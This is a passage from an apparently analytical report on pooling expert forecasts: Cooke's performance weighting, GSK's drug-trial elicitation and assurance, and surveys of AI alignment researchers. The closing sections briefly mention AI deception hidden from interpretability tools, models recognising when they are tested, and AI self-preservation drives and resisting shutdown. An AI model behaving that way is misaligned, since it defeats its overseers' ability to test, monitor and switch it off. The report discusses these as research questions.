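| 30%, 20%, 20%, 30% | 0.002 | 0.000001 |

Ranges that are far too wide can still do quite well. If five of ten true values fall in each middle interval and none outside, the score is 0.55. The analyst therefore also calculates an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. The information score compares the expert's distribution with one spread evenly over this interval:

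Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ),

where rₖ is the share of the interval's length that the expert's interval k takes up. If the whole interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert with percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one with 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. Halving the range roughly doubles the score. The analyst averages these scores over the test questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. Suppose expert A has a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of 0.55, and expert B has 0.10 and 1.15. The products are 0.46 and 0.12, so A gets 80% of the weight and B gets 20%. If A's distribution implies a 10% chance that a project will reach its cost target and B's implies 60%, the pooled chance is 20%. Equal weights would give 35%, which could change whether the funder backs the project.

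Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the pooled forecast the highest product of the two scores on the test questions. Cooke includes the cut-off to discourage gaming, because with it experts maximise their expected score in the long run only by giving percentiles they believe.

### Most experts fail

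Between 2006 and 2019, 530 experts took part in 49 studies, and only 140 (26%) had a calibration score above 0.05, a conventional threshold in statistics. In most panels, one or two experts passed. The best calibration score in a panel was usually at least 10,000 times the worst. Information scores vary much less, so the weights depend mainly on calibration.

The weights can therefore make a study's results depend on very few people. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 test questions before estimating how likely patients were to die within 30 days without surgery. The only two who passed were surgical residents, who together received 93% of the weight. They gave lower estimates than the others, so the weighted forecast was lower than the simple average for every case.

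There would be no reason to weight experts by such differences if they were just luck. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, which creates imaginary experts with no consistent ability. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. By their estimate, luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

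### Do the weights improve the forecast?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. In all but one, the performance-weighted forecast had the higher product of calibration and information on the test questions. This is weak evidence because the same questions and the same measure of success were used to choose the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to an earlier comparison of this kind.

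A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the test questions and check the forecasts on the rest. Clemen did this for 14 studies, leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of them. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least nine about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40.

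Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. For example, a coin might land heads five times and tails five times after one expert gave heads an 80% chance and another gave it 20%. The experts did equally well, so they get equal weight and the pooled chance of heads is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert seems better and gets four times the weight of the second. The pooled chance of heads rises to 68%, so the forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. The reverse happens when the analyst leaves out one of the heads, so the weights always favour the expert who gave the missing result the lower chance.

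Colson and Cooke instead used every possible set of 80% of the questions to choose the weights and tested the forecasts on the other 20%. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended this to 49 studies, including the original 33, and performance weights did better in 42. This many wins would be very unlikely if the methods were equally good.

The result depends on how the analyst splits the questions between setting the weights and testing them. When Colson and Cooke used only 20% of the questions to set the weights, performance weights did better in just 19 of the 33 studies. They argue that analysts can't identify the good experts from so few questions, which is plausible. But using 80% of ten questions to set the weights leaves only two for the test, far too few to measure calibration well.

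Performance weights outperformed equal weights because they gave narrower ranges, not because they were better calibrated. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecast would average about 0.5, so both scores are reasonable. But a funder who wants to know the chance of a breakthrough relies on the extremes of the distribution, where ranges that are too narrow do the most harm. For that funder, the narrower ranges may not be worth the lower calibration.

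Pooling the experts' whole distributions improved best estimates more than the choice of weights did. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave errors typically 1.46 times as large as using the median of the equally weighted pool, and 1.65 times as large as using the median of the performance-weighted pool. The equally weighted pool's errors were therefore only about 13% larger than the performance-weighted pool's. Even that difference is probably overstated, because the comparison used the same questions that had set the performance weights.

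### When test questions share a cause

Experts tend to go wrong on the same questions. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, looked at where the true values fell in the distributions given by 20 experts on ice sheets. Differences between questions accounted for 55% of the variation, and differences between experts for 2%. Cooke (2025) put these figures at 40% and 8% in 40 larger panels. Weighting some experts more than others can't correct a mistake that they all make.

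This also affects the calibration score, because the formula treats the test questions as independent. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) examined a panel that answered 21 questions about political violence in different regions and periods. An unexpected worldwide surge in violence could push many of the true values above everyone's range at once. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions carried only as much information as about 11 independent ones, or 8 to 15 depending on the assumptions.

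In the worked example, if the twenty questions carry only as much information as ten independent ones, the expert's score should be about 0.10 instead of 0.006. In Calleo's simulations with strong dependence, the usual formula gave as many as 68% of perfectly calibrated experts a score below 0.05, when only about 5% should have scored that low. Some of the experts who failed in published studies may have been unlucky in this way. But dependence can't explain most of the failures, because 75% of experts in 45 studies from the older and newer records scored below 0.05, and 53% would still do so if their questions were counted as half as many independent ones.

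Each additional question of the same kind helps less. If the correlation between any two questions is at least 0.25, any number of them is worth at most about 15 independent questions. Even a test with 30 independent questions would often miss moderate overconfidence. In the simulations, an expert whose ranges were 65% of the correct width scored below 0.05 only 65% of the time.

Calleo's simulations also cast doubt on the cut-off. When the analyst chose it in the usual way, one or two experts received almost all the weight, and errors on new questions were between 6% smaller and 1% larger than with equal weights. Without a cut-off, errors were 16% to 19% smaller than with equal weights. Correcting the calibration scores for dependence did not improve the forecasts. All these gains depend on skill carrying over to new questions, which Calleo built into the simulations.

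Weights in real studies can be just as concentrated, and they can also be unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 test questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights with every possible set of three questions left out. Seven experts' weights ranged from zero to 100% depending on which three were left out.

### Do good scores carry over to the real questions?

The cross-validation shows at most that experts who do well on some test questions also do well on others of the same kind. The method is useful only if they also do well on the real questions, and analysts rarely learn the answers to those. Some of what the test measures probably carries over. A person who gives ranges that are too narrow on the test questions is likely to do the same on the real ones. Knowing last year's results in a field is less likely to help with a forecast for 2045.

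Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect expertise. In an experiment by Cooke and Goossens, teachers at a technical training institution had significantly better calibration and information scores on technical questions than their students. But the teachers and students differed greatly in how much they knew, whereas a funder has to choose among specialists.

According to guidance on the method, test questions should be as close as possible to the real ones. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal test question as one whose answer is unknown when the experts respond but will be known later. Analysts often use questions that fall short of this. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the test questions were about past changes in food prices and the real ones were about prices after Brexit. An economist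 who knows a lot about how a bad harvest affects the price of bread might still have little idea how a new customs border would affect it.

The air-pollution experiment suggested that skill at judging single quantities may not carry over to judging correlations either. If a portfolio model needs both, experts would have to be scored on separate test questions for each.

### Test questions about research

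Questions about research can take a very long time to answer. In 2022 and 2023, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analysed forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 (*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*). A funder can't wait that long to calculate experts' weights, so the test questions have to be about something else.

Test questions can ask about finished projects whose results the experts haven't seen. A solar funder could describe twelve past proposals and ask how much each project reduced the cost of a panel. These questions closely resemble the real ones, but experts may have heard about the most successful projects, and the funder would have to include the failures. Test questions can also ask about results due within a year, such as the efficiency of a laboratory's next prototype or the outcome of an unpublished AI experiment.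 Experts can't look up the answers, but these questions mainly test whether they know the current state of the field.

A third approach is to ask about changes over past decades, such as how much the cost of batteries fell between 1995 and 2015. These questions at least cover the same length of time as the forecasts. However, an expert who remembers the answer, or has learned from it, may be no better at forecasting the next twenty years.

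Whichever kind of test question the funder uses, the questions should come from different periods and technologies. Using only questions about wind costs after 2014, for example, would have favoured optimists.

Many research outcomes are also successes or failures rather than quantities, so experts would give probabilities instead of percentiles. Checking the calibration of these probabilities takes many projects and may not identify the more useful expert. Nane and Cooke describe two imaginary forecasters who each give chances of rain between 5% and 95%, spread evenly over 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second is not, but it rains on 1% of the days when the second gives a chance below 50% and on 99% of the days with a higher chance.

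Nane and Cooke use this example to criticise the Brier score, a common measure based on the squared difference between probabilities and outcomes, because the second forecaster gets the better score. But a funder might prefer the second forecaster too. If the forecasts were for 1,000 research projects and the funder could back 500, the 500 that the first forecaster rated most likely to succeed would include 375 successes, while the second forecaster's top 500 would include 495.

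Research planners have rarely used the method. None of the 49 studies was about which research projects would succeed. Eight concerned the effectiveness of grants, but those grants were meant to enrol children in health insurance or reduce childhood obesity. The closest title to this subject in TU Delft's *Learn more*, a reading list on expert judgment, is a 1992 paper on project management. Baker and colleagues did not use the method to pool the energy surveys.

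The effort involved may be one reason. Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, and Cooke and colleagues say the hardest part is finding analysts qualified to run it. They recommend having a subject specialist help find test questions, and note that agreeing on the best ones often takes longer than thinking of them. O'Hagan's alternative, a group discussion that ends in an agreed judgment, needs no test questions to weight the experts.

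A funder who uses test questions can calculate the best portfolio twice, once with performance weights and once with equal weights. If the two portfolios are the same, the choice of weights doesn't matter. If they differ because one expert has most of the weight, the funder should find out why that expert disagrees with the others before moving any money.

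## Eliciting the chance that a drug trial succeeds

The drug industry regularly uses O'Hagan's alternative to scoring experts, in which the experts discuss the question and agree on a judgment. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2018) describes how the drug company GSK adopted it. GSK ran more than 30 elicitations in 2015 and 2016, and Best later reported a total of more than 60 in *Use of Informative Priors in Model-Informed Drug Development*. The results go to the boards that decide whether to fund the next trial.

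### The Sheffield protocol

O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the protocol at the University of Sheffield. At GSK, the experts usually estimate the drug's true effect, meaning the result a trial would give with infinitely many patients. The project's statistician and physician first prepare an evidence dossier, with data from earlier trials, published studies of competing drugs and regulators' reviews. All the experts read it, so they start from the same evidence. They also get about an hour of training.

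Each expert then gives a distribution without seeing anyone else's. GSK at first asked for quartiles, but some experts misunderstood them and produced U-shaped distributions that didn't match their beliefs. It now prefers to have experts place chips on a row of possible effects. With 20 chips, each represents a 5% probability, so an expert who places eight on "no effect" gives it a 40% probability.

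Next, a facilitator shows everyone the results and asks the experts to explain them. In one session, five experts disagreed sharply about how well patients would respond to the standard treatment. The two who expected a good response worked in primary care and were thinking of patients new to treatment. Two others expected a poor response because they were thinking of their patients in specialist hospitals, for whom the standard treatment had already failed. The facilitator made clear that the trial was for the more severe patients, and the group could then agree.

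Finally, the experts consider what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. They agree on the probability this observer would give that the true effect is below each of three values, and the facilitator fits a distribution to those probabilities. Nobody has to adopt the distribution as a personal opinion. If the group can't agree, GSK gives the board two distributions, with the reasons for each.

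This last step is controversial. Soares, Sharples and colleagues (2018), in *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, reviewed 21 elicitations in health economics and found that 14 combined the experts' answers mathematically, while only three sought a consensus. Some researchers avoided consensus because they thought it makes distributions too narrow. In one pilot, a group agreed on a median healing time that was longer than the time by which it expected 70% of patients to have healed, which is impossible. GSK itself sometimes uses a simple average when the experts' distributions largely overlap, after checking that the experts find it reasonable.

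### Hopes and beliefs

Dallow and colleagues found that when data are scarce, experts tend to describe the effect they hope to see. Many of them belong to the project team or treat patients who badly need a new drug. GSK tries to include some experts from outside the project, but outsiders often know less about the drug.

The form of the question can add to the optimism. Suppose an expert thinks a drug may well do nothing, but would have a sizeable effect if it worked and almost certainly wouldn't do harm. A curve with a single peak can't represent this belief. The expert may shift the whole curve towards larger benefits to keep it from extending into harmful effects.

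GSK therefore often asks experts how likely the drug is to work at all and how large its effect would be if it did. *Using prior elicitation and Bayesian thinking to help shape decision making* (Best, 2015) gives the example of a drug for a rare disease in which earlier drugs had failed. The experts' probabilities that it worked ranged from 10% to 40%, and they agreed on 25%. If it did work, they expected it to slow the patients' decline by about 30%. The phase 2 trial, a mid-sized test of whether a drug works, was negative. That result fits a forecast of 25%, but it would not have been surprising after a forecast of 50% either.

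### From a drug's effect to a success probability

An effective drug can still fail a trial, because patients vary and the trial includes only some of them. A trial's power is its chance of a positive result if the drug has a particular effect. Companies design most late-stage trials to have 90% power, but far fewer than 90% succeed. The power calculation assumes the drug has that effect, and the real effect may be smaller or zero.

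Assurance is the average of the trial's power over all the effects the drug might have, weighted by the experts' probabilities. If the experts give a 40% chance of no effect, 40% of a moderate effect and 20% of a large one, assurance is 0.4 times the power at no effect, plus 0.4 times the power at a moderate effect, plus 0.2 times the power at a large effect.

| True effect | Experts' probability | Chance of a positive trial | Product |
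|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| Moderate | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.320 |
| Large | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.198 |
| Assurance | | | 0.528 |

The trial has about a 53% chance of success. The first row uses 0.025 because the standard statistical test allows a useless drug that chance of looking effective by luck.

The experts only have to judge the drug, and a statistician can calculate the rest. The calculation also shows how much a bigger trial would help. Doubling the number of patients would raise the chance of detecting a moderate effect from 80% to about 98%, but would raise the assurance only from 53% to 60%. No trial of this drug could have an assurance above 61%, because the main risk is that the drug doesn't work.

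Companies often need two positive trials for approval. Multiplying 0.528 by itself gives a 28% chance that both succeed, but this is wrong because both trials test the same drug. The true effect is a common cause. The correct method is to square the chance of a positive trial in each row before averaging:

0.4 × 0.025² + 0.4 × 0.80² + 0.2 × 0.99² = 0.45.

The correlation between the two trials is about 0.7, although nobody asked the experts for one. The second trial has an 86% chance of success if the first succeeds and a 16% chance if it fails. A company that runs them one after the other can therefore save most of the cost of the second trial when the first fails, but a successful drug will reach patients later.

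Sometimes one trial has to succeed on two measures. *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest* (Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the drug company Novartis handled this for fevipiprant, an asthma drug that had to both reduce severe attacks and improve breathing. No earlier trial had measured the drug's effect on severe attacks, but one had measured its effect on a type of immune cell in patients' sputum.

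Holzhauer and colleagues used two methods from the Sheffield protocol. For a quantity that depends on an earlier one, such as the effect on attacks given the effect on cells, the experts first give a full distribution that assumes the earlier quantity is at its median. They then say how their median would change if it were very low, very high or somewhere in between. For two outcomes with no natural order, the experts give the probability that both will fall on the same side of their medians. An answer of 50% means the outcomes are independent. With the normal copula, a probability c implies a correlation of

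sin(π(c − 0.5)),

so an answer of two-thirds implies a correlation of 0.5.

### What changed at GSK

GSK's boards require a one-page summary of the experts' distribution and the assurance at every major decision. GSK can also split the assurance into a series of conditional probabilities to show when a development plan would resolve the main risks (Crisp, Miller and colleagues, 2018, *Practical experiences of adopting assurance as a quantitative framework*).

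In an example from Best's tutorial, a new drug had a 17% chance of success at the start of phase 2, largely because the experts thought it had a 50% chance of being no better than a placebo. Its chance of success would rise to 37% if it passed a check after 50 patients, and to 53% if it also passed a second check at 100 patients. A board that sees these figures can release the money in stages.

In another case, GSK was planning two large phase 3 trials, the last stage before approval, of a combination of two drugs for rhinitis (an inflamed nose). It had a positive result from a study that exposed patients to controlled amounts of allergen, but didn't know how well the result would carry over to everyday life. A statistical model based on similar drugs gave an assurance of about 80%. Six experts agreed on a distribution that gave about 55%, and the team decided to stagger the trials instead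 of running them at the same time.

Dallow and colleagues call the model's 80% over-optimistic. The experts had a good reason to go lower, because they thought very large effects were implausible and the model did not rule them out. But Dallow and colleagues give no phase 3 results to show that the experts' 55% was closer to the truth.

The experts' discussion can be more useful than the probability they give. Before a trial in a rare disease, one physician warned that doctors keen to enrol their patients might temporarily cut their usual treatment so that they had enough flare-ups to qualify. The doctors would then restore the treatment, and the patients would have few flare-ups during the trial, even on a placebo. Another physician expected doctors to respect the purpose of the entry rules. For what appears to be the same trial, Best reports an assurance of 78% to 89%, depending on the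 number of patients, if the second physician was right, and 43% to 57% on the experts' pooled view. GSK changed the entry rules and planned to adjust the trial's size if flare-ups proved rare.

In 2015, Best credited the programme with cutting the size of one phase 3 trial by 25%, saving more than £15 million and eight months. Several other trials gained an early check that would stop them if success looked unlikely. A smaller trial is a saving only if it still gives the right answer. These are also the company's own figures, and there is no comparison with similar projects that didn't use elicitation.

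### Experts' predictions compared with results

Holzhauer and colleagues report that the experts' judgments on fevipiprant, which Novartis collected before the phase 3 trials ended, agreed well with the results, but this is only one drug. Larger samples come from Jonathan Kimmelman's group at McGill University, which has asked researchers to predict trial results in advance.

The group measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The ranking score is the same one used for the Canadian inventions, so random guessing would give 50%.

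| Forecasters | Trials with results | Brier score | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 oncologists | 5 in each of 3 specialties | 0.29 | 52% |
| 148 specialists in breast and blood cancers | 25 | 0.21–0.22 | 70–73% |
| Lead investigators, each predicting their own trial | 104 | 0.25 | 76% |

The 137 oncologists scored worse than they would have by always forecasting 50%. They were about right on the overall success rate, with an average forecast of 34% when 40% of the trials were positive, but they couldn't tell which trials would succeed. Averaging their forecasts improved the Brier score to 0.25 but didn't improve how well the forecasts ranked the trials. But each specialty had so few trials that a few surprising results could have made the experts look worse than they were.

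The second group did better. Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, collected 1,217 forecasts and found that the experts had some ability to identify the trials that would succeed. Half of the experts had first predicted the results of five recently completed trials and received feedback on their predictions, but this made no significant difference. Feedback may still explain Sandoz's good record, because five trials are very little practice compared with years of watching a company's own drugs succeed and fail.

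*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) surveyed investigators about the trials they were running. Of the 4,443 investigators invited, 740 replied, and 104 of their trials had results by the time of the analysis. On average, the investigators gave their own trials a 60% chance of a positive result, and 43% succeeded.

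The investigators were much worse at predicting how the trials would run. They gave a 79% chance of recruiting enough patients and a 72% chance of finishing on time, but only 43% of trials recruited enough patients and 13% finished on time. A funder who asks for the chance of success by a stated date would get an overestimate for the same reason, even if the investigators were right about the drugs.

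The investigators' forecasts are still useful because they ranked the trials fairly well. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that poor calibration added 0.064 to the Brier score of 0.25. Removing all of this error, for example by replacing each forecast with the past success rate of trials with similar forecasts, would lower the score to about 0.19. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, since a correction fitted to these 104 trials would not fit new ones as well.

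Involvement in a trial may not be the main cause of the optimism. In *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response*, Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues asked neurologists about three trials, one each in stroke, multiple sclerosis and ALS. According to Benjamin and colleagues, investigators in those trials were no more optimistic about the treatments than independent experts.

None of this directly tests the Sheffield protocol. The lead investigators answered a survey designed to take at most five minutes, without a dossier or discussion, whereas a GSK session takes about half a day. The longer process may well produce better forecasts, but nobody has shown that it does.

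### Why drug trials are a favourable case

Before a trial begins, its protocol names the main outcome and the statistical test, which leaves little room to argue later about whether the trial succeeded. Experts can still have different patients in mind, as GSK found, but a facilitator can settle that by reading out the entry rules.

Thousands of past trials also provide base rates. Benjamin and colleagues calculated from 7,327 registered trials that 27% finished on time, a far better guide than the investigators' estimate of 72%. Practitioners disagree about how to use such figures. Dallow and colleagues describe one team that set the chance of no effect at 60%, roughly the industry's failure rate at that stage, without asking its experts. Fixing the probability guards against optimism but discards what the experts know about the particular drug. GSK instead shows its experts the rate and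 makes them justify any departure from it.

Results also arrive within a few years. Kimmelman's group began inviting investigators in 2013 and had 104 results by the middle of 2019. GSK could check its own forecasts in the same way, though Dallow and colleagues acknowledge that it will need to compare many of them with results to learn how good its experts are. With 60 completed trials, luck would typically move the share of successes by about 6 percentage points, so GSK should be able to detect optimism as large as the investigators' 16 points. But if its boards cancel the trials with the lowest assurance, GSK will never learn whether those forecasts were too pessimistic.

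## What alignment experts have been asked so far

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, even when the systems become too capable for people to check all their work. A research agenda is a line of this research with a shared aim and approach, and it usually contains many projects. One example is interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model.

GSK's experts estimate how likely a particular drug is to work. Surveys of alignment researchers have mostly asked the easier question of which kinds of research look promising.

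### Rating 105 research areas

The most detailed ranking comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Its *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. The team invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written papers the team considered good examples of work in each area, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated only the areas in categories they had chosen as matching their expertise.

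For each area, respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each statement and multiplied the two averages, for a score of up to 25.

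| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
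| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

Most of these averages are based on ratings from three or four people. If a fourth person had rated the importance of the top area, an answer of "neutral" would have dropped it to joint fourth place, and "strongly disagree" to joint fourteenth. Three of the top five areas are tests for particular dangers, and mostly the same three or four people probably rated all of them.

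O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings for either statement. The top area had only three importance ratings, so one fewer would have excluded it too. The 29 include every area in fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Hardly anyone rated these areas, so the survey gives no reason to think they are less promising than the 76 that remain.

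Experts disagreed most about building AI systems whose safety can be verified mathematically. The 12 people who rated this area gave it an average of 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability, but the standard deviations were 1.6 and 1.7 on a scale only four points wide. The next most disputed areas were the analysis of features and circuits inside models, a branch of interpretability, and the security of data centres.

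### Why the score is not an expected value

Multiplying tractability by importance is not the same as multiplying a success probability by a payoff, because agreement ratings don't specify either quantity. An expert who agrees that $10 million would bring significant advances might think the chance is 60% or 95%. An expert who strongly agrees that one area would significantly reduce the risk can't give a higher importance rating to another area that would reduce it ten times as much.

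The two statements also describe different events, measurable progress for tractability and solving the whole problem for importance. Suppose solving an area's core problems would be worth $1 billion, and spending $10 million has an 80% chance of producing measurable progress but only a 5% chance of solving them. Multiplying 80% by $1 billion gives $800 million, but the chance of a full solution is worth only $50 million. Partial progress may be worth something too, but the survey didn't measure how much. The score therefore favours areas where progress is easy to measure, which may be one reason tests and monitoring scored so well.

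The scores depend on how one numbers the answers. Research on how language models reason scored 17.5 (5.00 × 3.50), slightly more than research on evaluation methods, which scored 17.4 (4.14 × 4.20). Numbering the five answers from 0 to 4 instead reverses the order, with scores of 10.0 and 10.06. Starting the scale at 1 also means that no area can score zero, even if money can't help and spending it would therefore have no expected benefit. If everyone strongly agreed that an area was important and strongly disagreed that money would help, it would score 5, more than the 4 for an area that everyone rated 2 on both.

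Averaging before multiplying also hides disagreement. If half the experts give an area 5 on both statements and the other half give it 1 on both, it scores 9, the same as an area that everyone rates 3 on both. If O'Brien and colleagues had multiplied each expert's two ratings before averaging, the disputed area would have scored 13. Research on verifiable systems ranked 45th out of 76, but some of the people who know it best may consider it one of the most promising areas.

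Respondents mostly rated their own fields, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check how much this raised the ratings. Fifty-two of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both statements, which O'Brien and colleagues see as a strong signal for funders. But people usually choose a field because they think it matters and they can make progress in it. The bias was not universal, since the three people who rated the theory of how training finds good solutions gave its importance an average of only 2. They may value that theory for reasons other than preventing disasters.

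Different people rated different categories, so harsher raters could also have lowered a whole category's ratings. A cybersecurity specialist who gave a 3 might have been as enthusiastic as an evaluation researcher who gave a 4.

The survey had no questions about dependence between research areas. Several of the highest-scoring areas rely on tests, all of which could give misleading results if models learn to recognise when they are being tested. A test also prevents harm only if a developer or government acts on the result. A funder who backed the five top-scoring areas could therefore see all five projects fail for the same reason.

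### What the survey can support

The ratings are most useful where many people agreed. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden abilities, with a standard deviation of only about 0.6 for importance and 0.4 for tractability. The work on evaluation methods had 14 or 15 raters, who agreed almost as closely. A funder can be fairly confident that specialists in evaluation think well of both areas, though they are judging their own field.

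Comparisons within a category are also safer, because much the same people rated each area in it. About ten people rated several ways of supervising AI systems that are hard for humans to check. Debate, in which models argue and a person judges, scored 4.10 for importance and 3.50 for tractability, while training models on feedback from other models scored 3.10 and 2.80. Harsh raters can't explain this difference, because they would have lowered the scores for both methods.

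The survey is also a good source of questions for a proper elicitation. Access control for AI systems had an average importance of 4.75 but a tractability of only 2.75, so it would be worth asking experts what $100 million could achieve there. The survey used only one budget, so it can't show how the benefits grow with more money. Its list of areas also needs updating, because respondents suggested 16 more and O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained to reason at length raised new problems soon after the survey ended.

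### Predicting what colleagues think

A year earlier, AE Studio, a company interested in neglected approaches to alignment, had surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, almost all recruited through a post on the online forum LessWrong. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that respondents found evaluations and interpretability the most promising directions. These were followed by practical methods such as adjusting a model's training to remove deception, then plans to have AI solve alignment, and finally more theoretical work.

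Respondents also predicted how the community as a whole would answer. Their predictions were very accurate for these priorities but less accurate on other subjects. For example, most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years but thought that most of their colleagues did.

Predicting a colleague's opinion of interpretability is much easier than predicting what interpretability research will achieve. A researcher can learn which agendas are popular by reading forums and attending conferences. A prediction that 70% of researchers will call an agenda promising is correct if 70% do, even if the agenda later produces nothing. Judging how well people predict research results requires evidence from experiments whose outcomes are known.

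The same respondents generally did not think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. Their enthusiasm for evaluations and interpretability is consistent with this, because an agenda with a 5% chance of success is the most promising one if all the others have a 1% chance. The ranking would be the same if the chances were 50% and 10%, but a funder might then choose a very different budget.

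Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because these areas offer quick, measurable progress. Berg and colleagues take the survey as support for neglected approaches. That interpretation suits the company's interests, and researchers can believe the current agendas are inadequate without believing that any particular alternative is better. Still, a survey in which people rank a fixed list can't identify a good approach missing from the list.

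### Disagreement about risk

Experts who agree about a project's chance of success may still disagree about its payoff. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. Their beliefs formed two clusters. Experts in one tended to see AI as a tool people can control, while those in the other expected future systems to act as agents that people might not be able to control.

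The table gives average agreement with four statements, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

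The groups hardly differed on whether AI would develop a drive to preserve itself, but differed much more on whether people could switch it off anyway. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme, so the averages for that group are rough.

Suppose two experts both give a project a 20% chance of finding a reliable way to stop AI systems from resisting shutdown. One thinks success would lower the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. The other says 0.1 points, because they think people can always turn off the machines. The expected reductions are 1 point and 0.02 points, a fiftyfold difference, even though the experts agree on the chance of success. If an interviewer asked only whether the project was promising, the experts would seem to disagree about that chance.

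Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Unfamiliarity may make people less concerned, but less concerned people also have less reason to read about safety, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

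People who know an agenda well have usually joined the field because they believe its payoff is large, while people who doubt the payoff often don't know the research. A funder choosing experts could therefore ask specialists about the chance of success and a broader group about what success would be worth.

### Polls in 2026

More recent polls have come closer to asking about the assumptions behind agendas. In 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a research organisation that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, put statements to a panel of 14 researchers and then to readers of online forums. The readers cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements, as reported in CaML's *what is the alignment community thinking*.

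One statement was that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. If this is true, many interpretability projects could fail for the same reason. Among the forum readers, 84% agreed. The panel was more divided, with an average of +0.4 on a scale from -5 to +5 and a standard deviation of 2.6.

The share of people who agree with a statement is not the probability that it is true. If people agree with any statement they think is more than 50% likely to be true, then a statement everyone gives a 60% chance gets 100% agreement, and 84% agreement could go with an average probability anywhere from 42% to 92%. The panel's average is more useful, and converts to a probability of 54% if -5 counts as zero and +5 as 100%. But a portfolio model would also need each interpretability project's probability of success if the statement is true and if it is false,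 which the poll didn't collect.

CaML asked forum readers to treat their percentage agreement with a statement as the probability they gave it. It also defined some of the vaguer terms. One forum reader, who wanted to take part in principle, commented that the statements were too vague to forecast. The claim that benchmarks will become useless, for example, fails the clarity test because the answer could depend on whether it means 90% or 99.9% of benchmarks, and at what date.

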